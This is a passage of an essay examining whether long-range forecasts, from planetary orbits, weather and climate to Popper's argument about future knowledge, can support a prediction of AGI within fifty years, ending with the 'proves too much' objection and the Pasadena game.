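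Past the horizon, astronomers can still calculate probabilities. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the solar system's next five billion years 2,501 times, starting each run from slightly different positions consistent with observations. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. In one of those, the disturbance spread to Mars and the other inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 variations on that case. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, and Venus hit it in 18. These counts don't give the Earth's overall odds of a collision, because all 201 variations began from a run that had already become unstable.

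*Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) repeated the simulation with 1,600 runs. Mercury's orbit became unstable less often than in earlier estimates, and no run brought another planet close to the Earth. The two studies are compatible, since something that happens once in 2,501 runs could easily fail to happen in 1,600. The exact odds are uncertain because they depend on the type of numerical method and its accuracy.

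Long-range forecasts of planetary orbits depend heavily on using the right physical law. When Laskar used Newton's laws without general relativity, the chance of a collision involving Mercury within five billion years rose from about 1% to 60%. Relativity turns Mercury's orbit by an extra 0.43 seconds of arc a year, roughly the width of a small coin seen from ten kilometres away. This helps keep the orbit from turning at the same rate as Jupiter's. An error in the theory too small to notice in a forecast for next year can therefore change a forecast for billions of years ahead.

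We can be very confident that the Earth will still be in orbit in a billion years, though nobody can forecast where in its orbit it will be. We can often forecast further ahead by giving up detail, but giving up too much leaves nothing worth knowing. Ćirković and Walker recall that one of them told a class he could predict a hundred coin tosses in a row, then predicted "heads or tails" each time. The forecast about the Earth's orbit is better because a collision could prove it wrong.

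### Weather and the two-week limit

Errors in weather forecasts grow within days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical study of AI weather models, gives doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours. Dividing 35 hours by the natural logarithm of 2 gives a Lyapunov time of about 2.1 days. If we can tolerate an error 100 times the initial one, forecasts remain useful for 2.1 × ln 100, or about ten days. Making the initial measurements ten times as accurate would add about five days. A 2019 study of the real atmosphere similarly estimated that cutting today's initial error to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

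Many meteorologists think there is a limit to how far ahead we can forecast the weather, however good our measurements are, although the formula implies that good enough measurements could reach any horizon. They think this because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from weather features 500 kilometres wide to features 1,000 kilometres wide, two days to spread from 250 to 500, one day from 125 to 250, and so on. The total time stays under eight days, however small the feature where the error starts. This proposed limit is the strong form of the *butterfly effect*.

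The usual estimate of the limit for weather forecasts is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. People often credit it to Edward Lorenz, whose 1969 paper gave the theoretical argument. Later experiments with more detailed physical models put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

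Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on decades of past weather data, to test how far ahead the weather can be forecast. They ran a forecast for a past date, compared it with the actual weather, worked out how each starting value had contributed to the error, and adjusted those values slightly. They repeated this many times. Across 732 start times in 2020, the adjusted starting values cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 forecasts adjusted over a longer period, some skill lasted to 33 days, and the forecasts stayed good enough for practical use for 27.5 days.

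Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting values required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim claimed that such values exist, and that the two-week limit therefore can't be fundamental. But when they gave the same values to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21% at best, so much of the adjustment may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

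Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports this suspicion. They left the starting values alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of past weather. This cut its errors over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting values. Since either adjustment reduces the errors, a better fit does not show that the new starting values were closer to the truth. When they kept only the changes to the starting values that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, GraphCast's error reduction fell from 79% to 31%. They now say that possible overfitting makes them less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

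Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that models like GraphCast mostly lack the butterfly effect, because their training data leave out small, fast processes. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. In the version with 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew much as they do in physical models, and skill lasted only two days. They also trained similar models to run backwards and predict past weather from present weather, which worked for 6.5 days. In a physical model of the atmosphere this fails almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy the information. If GraphCast lacks the process that is supposed to cause the two-week limit, its skill beyond two weeks is weak evidence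 that the real atmosphere can be predicted that far ahead.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and concluded that these too struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they used a single start date and, in three of the models, small-scale differences between forecasts were already at full size at the start, leaving no growth to observe. Only the fourth model, NeuralGCM, started with small differences, and these did not grow as expected.

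The two-week limit has therefore held so far, to within several days. Forecasting the weather from past data alone was also considered impossible, because it was estimated to require about 10^30 years of records, but today's models do it with about forty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the estimate assumed forecasters would search the archive for a close match to today's weather and copy what came next. Neural networks instead learn general rules for how weather develops, including the average effect of small processes that the data leave out.

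### Why climate is easier to forecast than weather

In January, forecasters can't predict the weather in Leeds on 10 July, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January because Leeds will get more sunlight. Climate projections similarly predict averages over many years, which depend mainly on how much energy the Earth absorbs and emits. Greenhouse gases reduce the heat that escapes to space, so the surface warms until the Earth again emits as much energy as it absorbs. An error in today's wind measurements changes which days a climate model predicts will be stormy in 2050, but it has little effect on the average temperature predicted for that decade.

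To forecast the climate, scientists need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit. They call the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance the *forcing*, and measure it in watts per square metre. A climate model makes a conditional prediction of how much the temperature will change if the forcing changes by a given amount. To make the prediction unconditional, someone has to guess the emissions.

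*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with temperatures observed up to the end of 2017, according to NASA. It compared projected and observed warming first over time, then per unit of forcing.

Suppose a team had projected 0.3 °C of warming per decade because it expected forcing to rise by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade, but forcing rose by 0.4 and the world warmed by 0.2 °C. The projection was 50% too high and fails the first test. It passes the second because the world warmed by half a degree for each watt per square metre, as the team expected, so the error came from its guess about emissions rather than its physics.

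Most of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were on the second test, according to a summary of the study by Hausfather and colleagues. This is a good record, with horizons ranging from about ten years for the newest projections to nearly fifty for the oldest. However, it covers only global average warming, so we cannot judge from it how well the models forecast rainfall in a particular region. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, cited the result as a reason for more confidence in current models, but noted that real uncertainty remains about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases.

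More detailed models have not removed that uncertainty. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) discusses the "hot model" problem: some models in the latest completed international comparison respond so strongly to greenhouse gases that they may exaggerate future warming. To address this, the paper weights each model by how well it forecasts observations that were not used to fit it.

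A model can also reproduce past warming for the wrong reasons. If it exaggerates both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from air pollution, the two errors can cancel out until the air gets cleaner. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of standard tests for climate models, is meant to detect such errors. Pollution has been heaviest in the northern hemisphere, so one test checks whether a model reproduces how the north cooled, or warmed less than the south, while pollution was high. Another uses the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, a brief disturbance to the climate that scientists observed closely. But modellers already know how these episodes turned out, so passing such tests is weaker evidence than a correct forecast published in advance.

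Masrani's essay treats climate in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The main text presents it as a success for forecasts based on physical law, citing the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which describes how much more water vapour air can hold as it warms. The appendix, which draws on Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, is much more doubtful. It argues that forecasters looking eighty or a hundred years ahead lack the information that made weather forecasting successful, "basically rendering these predictions meaningless". It cites a 2008 survey in which only 19% of climate scientists thought that models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. It also quotes the forecasting researcher Armstrong, who told Silver that complex models had never worked for anything with many variables and much uncertainty.

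Hausfather and colleagues published a counterexample to Armstrong's claim more than a year before Masrani's essay, though their record does not stretch to eighty years. Masrani could still reasonably say that the laws support a modest prediction, that more carbon dioxide will make the world warmer, but not an exact temperature for 2100. On this view, a forecast can rest on laws and still be meaningless, so resting on laws isn't enough to make a long-term forecast reasonable. Whether it is reasonable also depends on how closely the laws, together with what we know about present and future conditions, determine the answer.

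### When people can interfere

The largest uncertainty in forecasting temperatures for 2100 is what people will do. Ćirković and Walker report that climate models project warming of roughly 2 to 6 °C above 1990 levels by then, and that the results differ more between social scenarios than between physical models. The scenarios include a gradual global turn to sustainable growth and a split into rival regions that burn more fuel. Climate scientists have not assigned probabilities to these scenarios. Ćirković and Walker object that projections are of limited use for policy without an estimate of how plausible their assumptions are.

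They see this as part of a general pattern and build an argument on it that they call the pessimistic meta-induction:

1. As technology advances, intentional action affects, or could affect, more and more of the universe.
2. Whatever intelligent beings can affect is less predictable than what they can't.
3. So our ability to predict the universe will decline over time.

Ćirković and Walker's main example is Halley's Comet. In 1945 astronomers could forecast that it would return in 1986, and in 2020 they could forecast that it would return in 2061. Both forecasts reach 41 years ahead, and the second uses better instruments and methods. But Ćirković and Walker think we should trust the second less, because by 2061 many governments and companies may be able to push a comet off course. They imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions doing this with a bomb. They admit that this is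 unlikely, but say the probability is above zero and rising.

The first premise looks sound. In September 2022, a year after the paper appeared, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The second premise is weaker, because people often make things more predictable on purpose. A thermostat steadies the temperature of a room, and a dam can even out the flow of a river. Ćirković and Walker remark that most predictions in physics are about equipment that physicists designed to keep out disturbances. Whether a system becomes less predictable when it comes within our reach depends on what people want from it and on the side effects of their other activities. Few people have any reason to move Halley's Comet, so confidence in the 2061 forecast should fall very little. Confidence in the forecast for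 the Sun should not fall at all, because nobody will be able to blow it up within fifty years.

The argument is harder to set aside over longer horizons. Masrani's footnote of "weak assumptions" also includes that no space aliens destroy Uranus in the next million years. He does not mention humans, who seem more likely than aliens to go there. Anyone who predicts unconditionally that the moons Cressida and Desdemona will collide is assuming that, over those million years, our descendants will die out, stay away from Uranus or leave its moons alone. That assumption is itself a forecast about humanity, over a period 20,000 times as long as the fifty years in the AGI forecast.

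## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Masrani's case against forecasting humanity's long-run future rests on Popper's claim that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. The claim sounds like a truism, but Popper thought he could prove it, and Masrani relies on the proof when he dismisses forecasts of AGI.

### Historicism and the five steps

Popper's target was *historicism*, his word for an approach to social science whose main aim is to predict history by finding laws, trends or patterns in it. Marxism was his chief example, because Marx claimed to have found the law by which capitalism would collapse into socialism. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) lists Plato, Hegel, Mill and Spengler among Popper's other targets.

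Popper also had political reasons to care about prediction. He was briefly a Marxist in his teens, and much later he told an interviewer that the doctrine had been a trap. In his view, people who believed science had shown socialism to be inevitable felt bound to help bring it about, and blamed those who resisted for needless deaths. Masrani sees the same trap in longtermism, with a safe superintelligence in place of socialism.

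Popper had worked out his main criticisms by 1935, according to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, but he thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced that he had now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". The refutation has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
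2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science that predicts history as theoretical physics predicts eclipses.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply and mass starvation would follow. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

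The last two steps have little bearing on AGI, because a person can forecast AGI without a general theory of history. Daniel made a similar point on the Forum, where he guessed that everyone in the discussion, including Greaves and MacAskill, would agree that history has no counterpart to theoretical physics. The case against the AGI forecast therefore has to come from the first three steps.

Popper's argument applies to the future only if knowledge continues to shape history, as few people would dispute it has so far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper expects this because the link between knowledge and history has been growing stronger, so it will very probably continue. That is a long-range forecast about humanity, extrapolated from a trend. It is a safe forecast, but anyone who uses it as a premise can't also hold that all such forecasts are groundless.

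The third step is stronger than the first two can support, which is why Popper limited his result. He wrote that it rules out predicting historical events only "to the extent to which they may be influenced" by new knowledge. Almost anything may be influenced by some discovery, so the restriction exempts little if we read "may be" strictly. On a more natural reading, a forecast is less reliable the more likely new knowledge is to upset it, and the forecaster has to estimate that likelihood case by case.

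Popper called the second step decisive. In the preface he supports it with one sentence: if human knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. This is true but gives no information about how hard the exam is.

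The objection is logically sound. The article then concedes that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge, and that this will probably continue. The second step therefore looks strong as a generalisation from experience, but Popper wanted more than a generalisation and thought he had it.

### Why a predictor cannot compute its own results

Popper gives the proof in *The Open Universe*, which he had mostly written by 1962 but did not publish until 1982. He concludes that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He had already announced this conclusion in the 1957 preface.

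Popper argued against what he called scientific determinism, the doctrine that anyone who knew the laws of nature and the present state of the world could calculate any future event as precisely as they liked. Laplace had imagined an intellect that could do this. Popper asked what would happen if that intellect were a physical machine that knew every law and made no mistakes in mathematics, but was part of the world it was predicting.

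Part of the difficulty is that a prediction must come before the discovery it predicts. Suppose a computer starts a calculation at nine that will finish at noon, and someone asks it at nine to predict the result. If it runs the calculation to get the answer, the answer arrives at noon, too late to be a prediction. If it uses a shortcut and has the answer by ten, there is no result left to discover at noon. Similarly, if a scientist works out on Monday what she would have discovered on Friday, she has already made the discovery.

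So far this is the truism again, with a clock attached. The stronger argument derives a contradiction. Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950, and Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, traces Popper's own early version of it to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In 1936 Turing had proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same reasoning works for predictions:

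1. Suppose that a program P correctly predicts whether any program will print "yes" or "no".
2. Write a program D that asks P what D itself will print, and then prints the opposite.
3. If P predicts "yes", D prints "no". If P predicts "no", D prints "yes".
4. P is therefore wrong about D, so no program can do what P was supposed to do.

If P and D run on the same machine, the machine has failed to predict itself.

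The physicist David Wolpert has since made this kind of argument much more general. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved results that apply to any device that observes, predicts or remembers. They assume only that the device is part of the universe it makes predictions about. They hold under any laws of physics, even without chaos or quantum randomness and with unlimited computing power. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), someone asks Laplace a yes-or-no question about the state of the universe at noon. The question is in effect "will your answer to this be no?", so he is wrong whether he says yes or no.

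These results are correct, but they are too weak to support the second step. They show that every predictor will get at least one question wrong, not that it will get every question about its own future wrong. For example, a program can announce that it will print the number 7 in an hour and then print it.

To apply the theorem to the growth of knowledge, Popper would have to show that questions about future discoveries are like the question about D, whose answer depends on what the predictor says. But the answers to most of them don't depend on the prediction. For example, whether a new vaccine works depends on the virus and the immune system, and predicting that it will work changes neither. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) makes the related criticism that Popper and Wolpert both require the predictor to be physically present in the world it predicts,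 so their definitions are better suited to asking whether the world as a whole is predictable than whether a particular process in it is.

### Probabilities

Popper attacked a doctrine about exact prediction, and he concluded that exact prediction sometimes fails. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by some date is not claiming exact foresight. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, agreed with Popper that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty", which leaves room for uncertain forecasts. On the Forum, Masrani said that a proof has to be logical but need not be mathematical. One critic accepted this but doubted that a proof without mathematics would have much bearing on probabilities.

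The critic was right about Popper's proof, but probabilities may not avoid the difficulty altogether. Wolpert extended his results to devices that work with probabilities. His earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, notes that giving a predictor random inputs doesn't help, because the impossibility holds for each input separately.

Takács describes a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. A superintelligent computer must announce at 11:59 which it will be, but the box contains a cheap circuit that reads the announcement and lights the other bulb. If the computer may instead announce a probability of red, the circuit can light blue when the number is 0.5 or higher and red when it is lower. If the computer announces 0.9, blue lights, and the squared gap between forecast and outcome (the quantity that the Brier score averages)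 is 0.81. If it announces 0.4, red lights, and the squared gap is 0.36. Its best strategy is to announce 0.5 every day, for a score of 0.25, which anyone could get without knowing anything about the box.

So a forecaster can be unable to predict well, even with probabilities, if something in the world reads the forecast and acts against it. Without that circuit, the argument doesn't rule out the computer scoring close to zero.

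### Predicting other people

Popper argues that because no predictor can predict its own results, no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. People do routinely predict what others will learn. For example, a chemistry teacher knows on Monday what her pupils will find out in Friday's experiment. This is consistent with Popper's proof, because she is not predicting her own results. But nobody already knows what humanity as a whole will discover, so Popper is entitled to treat humanity as predicting itself.

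A version of the argument also applies to one person predicting another. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers someone who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong, whom he calls a *contrapredictive*. Suppose this person chooses rationally, has all the predictor's information, and has time to work out what it implies. If it implied that they would choose tea, they would work this out and choose coffee. So the information either implies nothing about the choice or implies something false. This holds even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret, because the other person can reconstruct it.

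Scriven also rejected the reply that statistical forecasts avoid this problem. If you predict that I will pick from the first half of a list r% of the time, I can do so (100 − r)% of the time instead. This method fails when r is 50, because I would then do exactly as you predicted, but I could still make your prediction wrong by picking from the first half 80% of the time.

Scriven also concedes that the less specific a prediction is, the more confident we can be in it, even about a contrapredictive. This concession matters more for long-term forecasts. If someone must pick one of a hundred numbers, we can be fairly sure that they won't pick 100. Scriven's theorem rules out high confidence only in highly specific predictions.

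Philosophers disagree about where the paradox comes from. According to Takács, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers think it arises only if the predictor is inside the universe, the target learns of the prediction, and the target then does the opposite. If any of these conditions is missing, they think an accurate prediction is possible. Takács replies that they overlook the case where the predictor and the target are the same. Once the target finds out about the predictor, each affects the other, so the predictor has to predict itself.

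The contradiction depends on a target that does the opposite of what is predicted, and researchers don't decide whether to build AGI in order to prove forecasters wrong. People who read the forecasts may still react to them. McDonough suggests that Marx's forecast of revolution helped to defeat itself, because capitalists could read it and reform. A government alarmed by forecasts of AGI could likewise slow the work down, while an investor who believed them could speed it up. These reactions make forecasting harder but not self-contradictory, and a good forecaster has to allow for them.

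### The wheel and the aeroplane

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, illustrated Popper's idea with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the hub and the spokes, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it by describing it.

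MacIntyre limited his conclusion to inventions that consist essentially in working out "a radically new concept". The wheel story works because a wheel is so simple that explaining what it is comes close to explaining how to make one. Most inventions can be described without explaining how to make them. For centuries before 1903, people could describe a flying machine as a heavier-than-air craft that would carry a person and stay up under its own power, so they could predict one without inventing it. Mises Wire mentions television, which some people foresaw at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to build a set.

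Discoveries that nobody could have asked for in advance are at the other extreme. Before Wilhelm Röntgen noticed X-rays in 1895, no doctor was waiting for a ray that would show bones. A forecaster listing the coming advances in medicine at the time would have left out X-rays and everything that depended on them.

Virmajoki (2022), in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, draws on the philosopher Kyle Stanford to argue that such gaps are normal. Scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, and later scientists have found radically different ones that fitted it equally well. This supports Popper's second step better than his own proof does, since it comes from the record of science. It also shows why we should avoid forecasts about specific theories that nobody has thought of yet. In 1900 nobody could have put a probability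 on general relativity, but a physicist could have sensibly asked how likely it was that a better theory of gravity would replace Newton's within fifty years.

Scientists can sometimes predict what a future discovery will be. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and an observer in Berlin found Neptune there. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012.

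Virmajoki (2023), in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science*, reports an argument that seems to rule out predicting a discovery from a theory. Suppose a theory implies some new fact. If we don't already believe the fact, we can't have enough reason to believe the theory, and once we do have enough reason, the discovery is no longer in the future. This argument treats belief as all or nothing. Le Verrier was confident enough in his prediction of Neptune's position to tell an astronomer where to point a telescope, and the astronomer still learned something by looking.

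### Predicting that something will be discovered

This distinction came up on the Forum in December 2020, in the comments on Masrani's first essay. A commenter said that one can predict future knowledge using probabilities. For example, if I flip a coin now, there is a 50% chance that in a minute I will know it landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only *that* you will have some knowledge, which is very different from predicting what the knowledge will be. He compared it to the difference between saying that physicists will unify quantum mechanics with general relativity "sometime in the future" and spelling out the theory that does it.

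One critic replied that someone who gives the odds as 50% has predicted more than that they will know the result, since they would expect to know it whatever the odds were. This is right, and it shows that there is a middle position between predicting the answer and predicting only that we will know it. If I know the possible answers, I can assign each a probability without knowing which is true. I can only account for answers nobody has thought of by setting aside some probability for "something else".

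Masrani's reply concedes a great deal about AGI, because if Popper's proof does not rule out Masrani's sentence about the unified theory, it does not rule out "We will have AGI in the next 50 years" either. Both sentences describe an achievement by what it must do, without saying how anyone will do it. People can understand the AGI forecast now and, if they agree on a definition, check it in 2071. Nobody builds AGI by forecasting it, whereas the man in MacIntyre's story built the wheel by predicting it.

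The prediction of AGI is in one respect slightly better supported than the prediction of a theory that unifies quantum mechanics and general relativity. Such a theory may not exist in the form physicists hope for, but human brains already do what AGI is supposed to do, much as birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. Most people who think the brain is a physical system conclude that a machine could in principle do the same.

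The physicist David Deutsch, one of Popper's best-known admirers, accepts that conclusion. He has argued that AGI must be possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. But he doesn't think this lets anyone predict when AGI will arrive, because he thinks it requires a new philosophical idea. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for claims to know what is not yet knowable.

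Popper classifies forecasts by whether they have an "if", while Deutsch classifies them by whether they follow from a good explanation. For Popper, "the Sun will not explode in the next fifty years" is an unconditional prophecy, though a legitimate one, because we know from physics that its conditions are met. For Deutsch it is simply a prediction, because it follows from our explanation of how the Sun works. Deutsch's distinction is closer to what Masrani needs, since it separates the Sun from AGI without relying on how anybody words the forecasts. But we can't use it to find out whether the timing of AGI is knowable, because we have to settle that from the evidence before we can classify the forecast.

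### Predicting when

Masrani's sentence about physics has no date. A prediction that something will happen "sometime in the future" can never turn out false, because there is always more time for it to happen. A forecaster who says "in the next 50 years" can be wrong, and needs some idea of how much work remains to justify that date. This gives the sceptic a better argument than the one about self-prediction. It seems you must know what is missing to know how far away a discovery is, and if you knew exactly what was missing, you would already have most of the discovery.

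This problem is more serious for some projects than for others. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, they expected it to take 15 years, and they announced that they had finished in 2003. They could predict when they would know the sequence without knowing what it would be, because they knew how to read DNA, roughly how much there was, and that the methods were getting faster.

Virmajoki gives the example of governments that pay for expensive fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful. They pay because the experiments are good enough that we can expect to find out. Virmajoki concludes that arguments like Popper's are "seriously limited in their scope", because they concern only the content of discoveries, and people who plan research often need to know other things. He still accepts that the arguments against predicting content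 are strong, and recommends working out a range of scenarios instead. Scenarios without probabilities would not help much in deciding whether AGI is likely by 2071, though they might help people prepare for it.

If a solution depends on an idea that nobody has had, even experts can be badly wrong about the date. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Maynard Smith ended his review by complaining that Popper was too ready to call problems insoluble. Popper had suggested that the origin of life might be forever beyond scientific understanding, and Maynard Smith hoped to live to see the problem solved. Biologists were still working on it when he died in 2004. His hope about future knowledge made sense, but he had little evidence for when the solution would come.

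In 2021, AI researchers disagreed about which of these cases AGI resembled. Some thought it mainly needed larger models, more data and more computing power, which would make it a little like sequencing the genome. Others thought it needed ideas as new as those that made flight possible. Popper's argument can't settle this, because the disagreement is about AI rather than logic. Stanford's point about unconceived alternatives is a reason to doubt anyone who was sure either way, because existing methods might have run into an obstacle nobody had thought of or turned out to do more than skeptics expected.

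### What survives

Philosophers have been less impressed by the proof than Masrani is. In a 1978 paper, Peter Urbach concluded that none of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. McDonough thinks the argument refutes Marx, who claimed to be doing science, but not Spengler, who claimed to grasp the fate of civilisations by intuition. Spengler's forecasts escape the argument, however, only because he gave up any claim to rational support for them. Nicholas Rescher, who wrote about prediction and the limits of science for decades, was closer to Popper. He held that nobody can say now how future scientists will answer their questions, though we can predict some general features of their work, such as that new results will cost more to obtain.

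Rescher's position seems about right, and it preserves much of Popper's argument. Nobody can forecast the detailed content of science a century ahead, and any forecast that depends on those details is a guess. This is a serious problem for some longtermist calculations. Masrani points out that a later draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* gives six scenarios for the number of people still to come, ranging from 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species to 10^45 if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest figure depends on assumptions about engineering, consciousness and energy that nobody can yet verify, and on the assumption that nothing people learn over ten trillion years will lead them to do something else.

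Someone who forecasts that AGI will arrive within fifty years assumes much less. They don't have to claim to know how AGI will work, what it will be used for or what people will learn from it. Popper's argument would count heavily against anyone who did claim to know those things, and it should make us suspicious of detailed descriptions of the world after AGI. But it can't show that the forecast of AGI's arrival is nonsensical, so if that forecast is unreasonable, it must be because the evidence for it is too weak.

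## The objection that scepticism about prediction proves too much

Popper's argument is too narrow to rule out the AGI forecast, but most of Masrani's critics on the Forum thought Masrani's arguments were so broad that they would also rule out forecasts everybody accepts. Such an argument is said to *prove too much*, and people have been making this accusation, under one name or another, since the eleventh century.

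### The lost island

In the 1070s the monk Anselm, later Archbishop of Canterbury, argued that God must exist. He defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive of. If God existed only in people's minds, he reasoned, we could conceive of something greater, a God who also existed in reality.

Another monk, Gaunilo of Marmoutier, applied the same reasoning to an island in his exchange with Anselm, *In Behalf of the Fool*. Suppose someone describes a lost island more excellent than all other lands. If the island existed only in the mind, any real country would be more excellent, so the island must be real. Gaunilo said he would not know who was the greater fool, himself for accepting this proof or the other man for offering it.

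To object that an argument proves too much is to say that its reasoning must be flawed, because the same reasoning leads equally well to a plainly false conclusion. Masrani's critics probably knew the objection from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whose wording Masrani's definition closely follows. Alexander's example, in Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), is the claim that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. Nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, so by the same reasoning you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot. Alexander likes the objection because it lets you reject a long and complicated argument in seconds, without first finding the mistake in it.

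The objection is quick to make, but as a reader commented under Alexander's essay, it shows that an argument has a flaw without showing where. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic might mean by it: a premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, or the premises only weakly support the conclusion. Gaunilo's island example doesn't identify which of these problems Anselm's proof has. It also doesn't settle whether God exists, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Similarly, long-term forecasts might be groundless even if Masrani's arguments against them fail.

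The objection also fails if the two arguments are not truly parallel. Anselm replied that his reasoning worked only for the greatest conceivable being, which, unlike an island, nobody can conceive of as not existing. Another reader of Alexander's essay, Gilbert, gave a clearer case of a false parallel. Someone says that slavery is wrong because masters beat slaves, and someone else answers that marriage must then be wrong too, because some husbands beat their wives. Gilbert replied that treating people as objects is the whole point of slavery, whereas in a marriage it is an abuse.

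Finally, the objection works only if the other side rejects the second conclusion. Gwern's *One Man's Modus Ponens* discusses the saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. Two people can agree that A implies C, but one believes A and so accepts C, while the other is sure that C is false and so rejects A. Anyone accused of proving too much can therefore accept the supposedly absurd result, as Masrani does with one of the examples below.

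### Party guests, dice and infinitely many futures

Masrani claimed that the expected number of future people is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. Daniel's counterexample was the turnout at his Christmas party, and Thornley's was the roll of a die. There are infinitely many ways to roll a die, because someone might shout "1", "2" or any other number while it is in the air, but we should still give each face a probability of one-sixth.

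The parallel is good, and in this case we can also find the flaw. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads. You might need any number of tosses, so there are infinitely many possible outcomes. But their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one, and the expected number of tosses is two. So an expected value can be defined even when there are infinitely many outcomes. We can also assign probabilities to those outcomes, unless we insist on making them all equal. We don't need to do that for Thornley's die, because we can put every future in which it shows a four into one group and give the group a probability of one-sixth, without deciding how likely each shout is. "We will have AGI in the next 50 years" likewise sorts all futures into two groups. We can't work out how likely each group is by counting its futures, but each group can still have a probability.

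Cotton-Barratt doubted that infinity was what really bothered Masrani. He pointed out that the difficulty would disappear if we were certain that the universe and its lifetime were finite, but he did not think Masrani should then drop the complaint. In his February 2021 essay, Masrani replied that physics doesn't limit which futures are possible. We use it only afterwards, to give physically impossible futures a probability of zero. But futures with zero probability add nothing to an expected value, so this reply doesn't answer Cotton-Barratt's point.

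Masrani then offered a better example of an undefined expected value, the *Pasadena game*. You toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the stake is 2^n/n dollars, which you win if n is odd and lose if n is even. The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2^n, so multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms add up to about 0.69. If we take two losses after each win, the same terms become 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which adds up to about 0.35. We can get any total by choosing a different order. The game has no expected value because its rules don't determine which order is right.

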